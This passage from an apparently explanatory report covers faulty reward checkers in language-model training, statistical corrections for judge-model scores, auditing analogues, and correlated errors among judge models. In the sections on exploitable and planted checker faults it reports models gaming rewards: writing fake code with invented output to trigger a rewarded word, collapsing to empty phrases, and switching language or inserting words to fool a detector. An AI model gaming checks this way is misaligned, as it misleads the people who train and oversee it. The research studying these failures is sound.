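|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
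| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

According to their theory, if *m* + *a* is below 1, random mistakes only slow training, and the model eventually becomes as good as it would have with a perfect checker. The experiment can't confirm this because it ended after 1,410 training steps with the gaps still open.

Misses did more harm than false alarms in the two rows where 1 − *m* − *a* is 0.3. Early in training, about 87% of the model's programs were wrong. A checker that passes 70% of those and every correct program gives 83% of its rewards to wrong programs. A checker that rejects every wrong program and 70% of correct ones gives few rewards, but they all go to correct programs. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that the model would at first learn more than twice as fast from the stricter checker, and the reverse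 late in training, when most programs are correct.

The effect of random mistakes also depends on how they are grouped. If the checker reverses its verdicts on all the answers to one question, training adjusts the model in the opposite direction to the correct one. When this happens to 20% of questions, the other 80% outweigh them, leaving 60% of the original signal on average. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that reversals at this rate lowered a model's score on simple programming problems by less than one percentage point, although the margin of error allows a loss of almost three. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual programs seemed to do more damage. The model's best score was then 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed all verdicts on 10% of questions and 90.0% with no reversals, but the 86.4% figure comes from only two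 training runs.

Tolerance also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, a Qwen model lost less than four points in mathematics when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. The formula predicts only slower learning in both cases, so a value of *m* + *a* below 1 doesn't guarantee that training will work.

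### Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit

The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that *m* and *a* are both 0.1 for ordinary answers, but the checker always accepts wrong answers of one kind. Model A is right 60% of the time and never gives that kind of answer. Model B is right 50% of the time, and another 20% of its answers are of that kind.

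| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from right answers | 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Reward from ordinary wrong answers | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Reward from wrong answers that always pass | 0 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Average reward | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Training would favour model B, although it is right less often than model A. Model B would earn more reward even if only 9% of its answers were of the kind that always passes.

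Measuring the checker's error rates might not reveal that it ranks the two models in the wrong order. *m* + *a* is 0.2 on model A's answers and 0.56 on model B's, because the checker passes 46% of model B's wrong answers. Both sums are below 1, so the checker tells right answers from wrong ones better than chance for each model.

### The theory of corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this problem in general. In their mathematical model, an agent chooses actions that take it from one state to another. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only a possibly corrupted version:

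observed reward in *s* = *C*ₛ(true reward in *s*)

The corruption function *C* can differ from state to state. One example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. It collected many points but lost every race. In the lagoon, the observed reward was high and the true reward was zero.

An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the truth. Without limits on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every world. For any world, there is a mirror-image world in which a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.8 becomes 0.2 and so on, but a different corruption function keeps all the observed rewards the same. An agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it acts identically in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so it can only do well in one by doing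 badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues prove that even when only a few states are corrupt, an agent that pursues the highest observed reward can suffer nearly the maximum regret, because the state that looks best may be one of the corrupt ones. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly if it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

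Several independent sources can solve the problem. Suppose the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. If at most *q* states give false reports, the agent can go with the majority of more than 2*q* reports. With two faulty sources, five reports are enough, because the three true ones agree. A single report from a state whose reports are known to be true would also be enough.

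When a developer uses several judge models, the hard part is limiting *q*, because the judges can share errors. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that the votes of nine leading judge models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

If there are no other sources, an agent can limit the damage by optimising its reward less strongly. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random from all the states with high observed rewards instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This guarantee only holds if there are many good states and the agent can stay in whichever state it picks, which is rarely possible outside simple examples.

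### Planting faults in a checker

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted specific faults in a perfect checker and used it to train two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, both models got roughly 20% of the sums right.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, correct after training | OLMo3-7B, correct after training |
|---|---|---|
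| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had such different effects because the models wrote different things along with them. A response that began with "Certainly" usually continued with ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every response contained the word and therefore passed, the models had little left to learn from. To get "python" into a response, they wrote what looked like a computer program and invented its output, so training rewarded them for making up numbers.

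A fault in the checker matters only if the model comes across it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with a model already trained to follow instructions, that model never wrote "python" and learned the sums normally. The original models also didn't exploit the word when it worked only half the time.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained models would be. A checker that accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low trained better models than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start. The one-sided checker probably trained models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

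Models can often work around a checker that wrongly rejects answers. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both models still improved at arithmetic, but more slowly.

### Faults in real checkers

A checker that reads only part of an answer can be exploited without a secret password. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task whose answer is six pairs of digits, but the checker reads only the last pair. It never rejects a right answer, but a response with five wrong pairs can earn the full reward.

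Some judge models have a weakness much like the planted one. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept empty phrases that usually introduce an argument. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

Weak tests are not always so harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that were too lenient by accident. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests raised the model's reward in training by about eight points but hardly changed its accuracy on stricter tests, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed.

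### Answer keys that stay wrong

Randomly reversing the checker's verdicts does not imitate a faulty answer key well, because a wrong entry in the key stays wrong every time the model sees the question. On that question, the checker rejects every right answer, so *a*, the share of right answers rejected, is 1. It passes only answers that repeat the key's mistake, so the signal 1 − *m* − *a* equals −*m*, where *m* is the share of wrong answers passed. If the model sometimes makes the same mistake, the signal is negative, so training favors the mistake over the right answer. An average over all questions does not show that this happens on individual questions.

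Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training a model on entirely wrong answer keys in mathematics gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than training on correct ones. It was no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. Some researchers had concluded that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong keys, but 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys behind one such result were correct. Those keys were a language model's answers that didn't match the official ones. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the comparison program had failed to recognise an equivalent one. Zhu and Kang removed the correct keys before training on the rest.

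The wrong keys were the model's own typical mistakes, so it could match them easily. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, because training rewards the model for errors it already tends to make. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

When only a tenth of the keys were wrong, the model lost about 1.5 points. That error rate is more realistic, but keys written by people can contain far more errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular collection for training models to write database queries and had to correct 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

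### What corrections recover

If *m* and *a* are known, a developer can adjust the rewards so that right answers earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0:

corrected reward = (reward − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *a*)

With *m* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.1, a pass is then worth 1.14 and a fail −0.29. This adjustment doesn't identify which answers the checker got wrong. Many training programs also cancel it by afterwards subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) therefore applies its correction after that step. According to Gupta and Joshi, it gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

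Another method estimates the false-alarm rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small judge model. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when researchers made the checker reject certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with the faults of real checkers. Zhu and Kang found that the method didn't help even when they gave it the true error rate of their answer keys, a single figure for the whole dataset that doesn't identify which keys are wrong.

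Developers can also improve the checker. In one study from the review, a small model re-examined every answer the checker rejected, which gained 2.6 to 2.8 points. Like discrepant resolution in medicine, this method rechecks only one kind of verdict, so it can't find wrong answers that passed. Another study trained judges to resist the meaningless phrases that had fooled them. This prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred before, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

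Egashira and colleagues tried alternating between the faulty checker and a perfect one. When the faulty checker rewarded the word "Certainly", using the perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to repair most of the damage. When it rewarded "python", they had to use the perfect checker at every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the models kept writing the rewarded word but learned to combine it with correct working.

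### Improvement under random rewards

If the checker assigns rewards by coin toss, *m* + *a* is 1 and the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Yet in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

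One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that training with random rewards led the model to retrieve these memorised answers. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve its performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised.

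Another explanation is clipping, which limits how much one training step can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a 50% chance of appearing next can rise to 60%, but a word with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%. Some researchers think this strengthens what a model already tends to do, including useful habits such as working through a problem in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* combines the two ideas and suggests that clipping brings out memorised answers.

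*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether clipping bias provides a useful signal. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper concludes that the bias is too small to provide one, and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the experiments used different models, prompts and settings.

Whichever explanation is right, a rising test score doesn't show that the checker works. A developer can find out how much the checker contributed by repeating the training with random rewards and testing both models on problems written after the original model was trained. Much of the research on faulty checkers would benefit from this comparison, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

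### Learning from a weaker teacher

Earlier research on faulty supervision gave more reason for optimism. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones, to simulate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A strong model can outperform its teacher by relying on what it already knows where the teacher is wrong. The strongest student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

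But the 2023 study warned that the pattern of the teacher's mistakes matters as well as their number, and compared random mistakes with ones the student could easily imitate. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, state the condition precisely: a student corrects its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. For example, if a clerk mislabels one letter in ten as a memo at random, no simple rule fits those mistakes, so a student does best to learn the real difference between letters and memos. But if the clerk labels every unsigned letter as a memo, a student can learn that rule exactly.

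Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were easy to imitate in this sense because they were the model's own mistakes, and the model didn't overcome them. A more capable model may recognise a teacher's errors better, but it can also learn more complicated rules about what the teacher will accept. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that some models avoid exploiting a checker's faults only because they are too weak to produce the necessary answers.

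## Can a small trusted sample correct a large untrusted record?

Carefully checking a few hundred randomly chosen items takes far less work than checking the whole record, and it gives an estimate of the record's average error. That estimate is enough to correct a total or a score, but it doesn't fix the entries that nobody checked. Unlike a test with deliberately planted errors, a random sample contains the mistakes that people and programs really make.

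### Correcting a ledger

Auditors call their version of this method difference estimation. Suppose a ledger of 10,000 entries adds up to $5 million. An auditor draws 200 entries at random, determines the correct amount for each, and finds that the ledger overstates them by $3 on average. Over 10,000 entries that comes to $30,000, so the corrected total is $4.97 million.

The auditor could also ignore the ledger and multiply the sample's average correct amount by 10,000. But if the entries range from $5 to $5,000, that average depends heavily on which large entries are in the sample. The errors usually vary much less than the amounts, so the auditor can estimate the average error more precisely from a small sample.

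Accountants knew about random sampling by 1933, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report from the US National Academies, but serious work on estimating dollar errors began only in the late 1950s. In 1972 the AICPA published a manual for practitioners, *Auditor's Approach to Statistical Sampling, Volume 5. Ratio and Difference Estimation*. The IRS, the US tax authority, will consider accepting only a few methods, including difference estimation.

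In 1970 the statistician Tenenbein worked out a similar method for classifications, known as double sampling. A cheap, error-prone procedure classifies a large sample, and an expensive, accurate one classifies a random part of it. Tenenbein showed how to choose the two sample sizes to get the most precise estimate for a given budget.

### Correcting a judge's score

A judge model's verdicts are also a cheap record. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it passes 70% of a model's answers overall. If *θ* is the share of answers that are really right, then:

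0.70 = 0.95*θ* + 0.30(1 − *θ*)

*θ* = (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 0.62

The model is therefore right about 62% of the time. This figure comes from taking the formula for the average reward in training and solving it for the model's accuracy. Rogan and Gladen introduced this correction to medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They warned that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

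An evaluator has to measure the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 70% of them, and experts carefully audit another 400 random answers that the judge has also graded.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 236 | 12 | 248 |
| Wrong answers | 48 | 104 | 152 |
| Total | 284 | 116 | 400 |

On the audited answers, the judge's score is 71% and the true score is 62%, so the judge is nine points too generous. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract this difference from the judge's score on the large sample:

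corrected score = 0.70 − (0.71 − 0.62) = 0.61

The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, has two sources. One is the estimate of the judge's bias from 400 answers, and the other is the judge's average over 10,000. The judge's error on an answer is 1 if it passes a wrong answer, −1 if it fails a right one, and 0 otherwise. The judge is wrong on 15% of the audited answers, so the variance of this error is 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142, and the variance of its verdicts is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21:

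standard error = √(0.142 ÷ 400 + 0.21 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.019

The 400 audited answers alone would give a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400), or 0.024. To reach 0.019 without the judge, the experts would have to audit about 630 answers.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their method is the difference estimator from survey sampling when the target is an average. They extended the idea to medians and regression coefficients, without assumptions about the prediction errors. But if the judge is poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

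Double sampling instead uses the audit to estimate how many of the judge's passes and fails were right answers. In the audit, the experts found that 83.1% of the answers the judge passed were right, as were 10.3% of those it failed. The judge passed 70% of the 10,000 answers and failed 30%, so the estimated share of right answers is 0.70 × 83.1% + 0.30 × 10.3%, or 61.3%.

| Method | Estimated share right | Standard error |
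|---|---|---|
| Audited answers alone | 62.0% | 2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60.4% | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 61.0% | 1.9 points |
| Double sampling, or PPI++ with the best weight | 61.3% | 1.8 points |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. It uses the audit only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores that 62% of the audited answers were right. It then divides by the gap between the judge's two pass rates, which magnifies any mistake in measuring them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

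*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) emphasises a different advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction. It still works when the audited answers and the large sample contain different shares of right answers, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose the experts had deliberately audited 200 right and 200 wrong answers. A judge that passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would pass 62.5% of them, 12.5 points too many. Subtracting 12.5 points from the judge's 70% pass rate on the large sample gives 57.5%, about four points too low, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 62%.

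Lee and colleagues also asked when the corrected score is more precise than a direct audit using the same labels. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it must give the correct verdict at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's scores, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

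### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't raise this limit.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000 answers. In the best case, all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, so it flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Only the flagged answers are then uncertain, and each is equally likely to be right or wrong. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so 100 trusted labels estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 180 would without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers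 and flags 50 right ones, the 100 labels are equivalent to only about 125. When the model and the judge are both 99% accurate, they are equivalent to 198 in the best case.

A judge that passed everything would also be 90% accurate on this model, and its verdicts would be worthless. What matters is the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

most that one trusted label can be worth = 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

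Dorner and colleagues show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. This limit does not apply to the audit of 400 answers above, because the judge was right about 85% of the answers and the model got only 62% right. Even so, with unlimited verdicts from that judge, the 400 labels would be only about as informative as 744 labels without a judge.

If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit on label savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten. A judge could have this advantage when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when a strong model grades a weak one. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, savings exceeded a factor of two mainly when leading models graded a far weaker one. The proof also assumes that evaluators choose answers to audit purely at random.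 Dividing the answers into groups and sampling from each group might save somewhat more, but for the strongest models, adding a judge to such a sample still rarely saved more than half of the labels.

Evaluators still need to correct the judge's scores, because uncorrected scores can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the answer key. Model A gets those 80 right and ten more, while model B gets the same 80 right and five more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, the key marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so model A scores 90 and model B scores 95.

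Many judges are too weak to save even a few labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judge scores with workers' own ratings and found that the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings, so even an ideal linear correction could reduce the standard error by only about 4%. Adjusting the judge's scores to match the workers' average removed almost all the bias, but replacing the scores with a constant did about as well.

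### Reusing one judge's error rates for several models

An evaluator who compares ten models can measure the judge's error rates once and use them for all ten, but only if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on every model's answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, passed Qwen's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but the gap was only nine points for Gemma.

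| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology |
|---|---|
| True scores | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates | −33.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with separate audits | +14.9 points |

The shared correction made the comparison much worse, and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked statistically significant. Auditing each model separately put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead, and the interval also excluded the true lead.

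Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model before sharing them between models. This uses up some of the labels that sharing was meant to save, and it doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. In mathematics, the difference between the judge's performance on the two models could have been due to chance, and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of response.

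Correcting for a suspected bias without trusted labels is riskier still. Judges often prefer long answers, so an evaluator might adjust for length. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that in one set of news summaries, people also scored the longer ones higher. After adjusting for length, the method identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

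All these corrections need someone who knows the right answer, and perhaps nobody does when a problem spans several fields. A cardiologist may still be sure that a patient has no heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial judgements to score an AI system.

Each question has *K* possible answers, each in one specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in that field is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, while a no rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

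With four options, a wrong answer from the system has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out, while a right answer never is. If the system picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time, it must be wrong about 30% of the time. In general, where *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option:

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Here the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Each ruled-out option carries less information than a full answer, so the evaluator needs more of them to match the precision of ordinary labels. It needs 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ accuracy times as many, which at an accuracy of 0.7 is about 3.9 times with four options and 12.4 times with ten. Yin and colleagues combine both kinds of label and used the resulting scores to improve AI agents automatically.

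Multiplying by *K* − 1 also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. Suppose 2% of the options they rule out are actually correct, and the system is right 70% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. The method would then estimate its accuracy at about 66% with four options and 58% with ten. The method therefore suits specialists who are almost never wrong within their own field.

### Learning when most records are bad

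Producing a clean set of records to train on is harder than correcting an average. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied this problem in 2017, assuming that only a fraction of a large dataset, perhaps a fifth, is genuine and that an adversary may have written the rest.

If four-fifths of the records are forged, the forger can build four false datasets, each as large and consistent as the genuine one. No program can tell from the records alone which of the five is genuine. Charikar and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on how the genuine data varies, a program can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The program can then use a small set of verified records to choose an answer from the list.

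For a single figure, such as the average weight of a delivery, an auditor could just average the verified records. The method is more useful when each record has thousands of variables. A few dozen verified records may then be far too few to learn from but enough to choose between five candidate answers. The guarantee weakens as the share of genuine records shrinks. The verified records also have to come from the same source as the genuine ones.

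### When the trusted sample misleads

Reviewers may want to skip answers that take hours to check. Suppose a judge is 25 points too generous on the longest fifth of answers and five points too generous on the rest, for an average bias of nine points. Reviewers who check only the shorter answers will measure a bias of five points, and the corrected score will be 65% instead of 61%. Checking more short answers won't fix this error. If answers have unequal chances of selection, the evaluator can correct for that by weighting the results, provided the chances are known, but weighting can't account for answers that had no chance of selection.

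A sample can also miss errors because they are rare. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a study of 55 sets of customer debts in which a typical set had errors in 2.4% of its entries, and a quarter of the sets had errors in 0.4% or fewer. At 0.4%, a random sample of 100 entries has about a two-in-three chance of containing no errors. If it contains none, difference estimation puts both the total error and its standard error at zero, as if the auditor had proved that the set had no errors. The researchers had chosen sets with many errors, so the problem may be worse in ordinary ones.

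If 100 random entries contain no errors, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of all entries are wrong. To turn this into a limit in dollars, auditors developed dollar-unit sampling, which draws random dollars instead of random entries, so a $5,000 entry is 1,000 times as likely to be in the sample as a $5 one. If no entry can be overstated by more than its full amount, an auditor who finds no errors in a sample of 100 dollars can be 95% confident that a $5 million ledger is overstated by less than about $150,000. Like vouching, the method can't find missing entries.

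A judge's error rates can change after the audit, especially if developers train a model against the judge. Suppose the judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. The model then learns to write more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge passes 60% of them, but the model is still right only 60% of the time. The judge's pass rate rises from 69% to 81%. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give an estimated accuracy of 78%. A fresh audit of the trained model's answers would expose the mistake.

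A correction also doesn't help if the experts make the same mistakes as the judge. In the audit of 400 answers, the judge passed 48 wrong ones. If the experts also passed 20 of those, the judge would appear to overstate the score by only four points, and the corrected score would be 66% instead of 61%. This estimate would be less accurate but look more precise, because the judge and the experts would disagree less often, which would lower the standard error from 1.9 to 1.6 points.

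Some "trusted" labels come from models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 folders of code in the test set, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that agreement with most of these labels is therefore agreement with a model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses about 100 trusted labels to estimate how much several judges share errors. Random mistakes in those labels hardly affected the estimate, but the paper warns that systematic mistakes could distort it.

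Auditors can apply double sampling to their own work. *A Mixed Model for Double Checking Fallible Auditors*, by Raats, Moors and van der Genugten, presents a model in which an expert rechecks some of the records an auditor has already checked, and the results correct the auditor's estimate. The model assumes the expert never makes a mistake.

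## What can be checked when no record can be trusted?

An evaluator with no trusted labels can still compare untrusted verdicts with one another. If several checkers make independent mistakes, the evaluator can work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree, but these agreement rates can be badly misleading if the checkers make the same mistakes.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three checkers have each passed or failed the same few thousand invoices, and nobody knows which invoices are wrong. Checkers A and B agree on 82% of them, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 68%. Assume that each checker is as likely to make a mistake on a correct invoice as on a wrong one, and that the checkers' mistakes are independent.

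Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *a* and *b* are the accuracies of A and B:

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

The second line rearranges the first so that each checker contributes one factor, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect checker. For the three pairs, these products are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.36. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

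(2*a* − 1)² = 0.64 × 0.48 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.853

A's factor is therefore 0.924, and its accuracy is about 96%. The same calculation gives about 85% for B and 76% for C. The agreement rates would be the same if all three checkers reversed every verdict, so the evaluator must also assume that the checkers do better than chance.

Statisticians call this approach latent-class analysis, because the true class of each item is hidden. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a version for doctors who classify the same patients. It allows for each doctor making different kinds of mistake at different rates, and it alternates between estimating the patients' true classes and the doctors' error rates until the estimates stop changing. A year later, Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate the tests' error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease.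 Like the corrections for imperfect diagnostic tests, these methods normally assume conditional independence.

Now suppose A and B are copies of the same program, C is independent, and all three are 76% accurate. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 63.5% of invoices (0.76² + 0.24²).

| Checker | True accuracy | Accuracy implied by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 100% |
| B, a copy of A | 76% | 100% |
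| C, independent | 76% | 64% |

The two copies appear perfect, and the third checker, the only one that adds information, appears much less accurate than it is. The error doesn't show up in the calculation, because three unknown accuracies can be fitted exactly to the three agreement rates. A fourth independent checker, also 76% accurate, would expose the problem, because leaving out either copy would then give an estimate of 76% for every remaining checker.

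Extra checkers don't help if they all rely on the same faulty price list. Each checker's verdicts then match the list except for its own random errors, so the method measures how accurately each checker follows the list.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two such models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

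Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models grade answers without a key. Every judge favoured models that made mistakes similar to its own. For example, a large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The preference remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

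A panel of judges therefore contains fewer independent opinions than members. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates the panel's effective size as:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Its ten judges, from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)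 likewise found that its panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared models on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between its two best models, from Anthropic and Google, while the weaker models' correlations averaged 0.90.

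Wrong labels in an answer key can make strong models' errors look more similar than they are. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 4% of the key's labels are wrong. On the mislabeled items, both judges are usually right, but the evaluator counts both as mistaken. Each judge then appears to be 91% accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.40 instead of zero. Random label errors hardly affected the estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, but its ten small judges were right only about 63% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about judges that are right 92% of the time.

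For small models, at least, most of the shared error seems to be real rather than a result of mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 of them for rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing those changed the average error only slightly.

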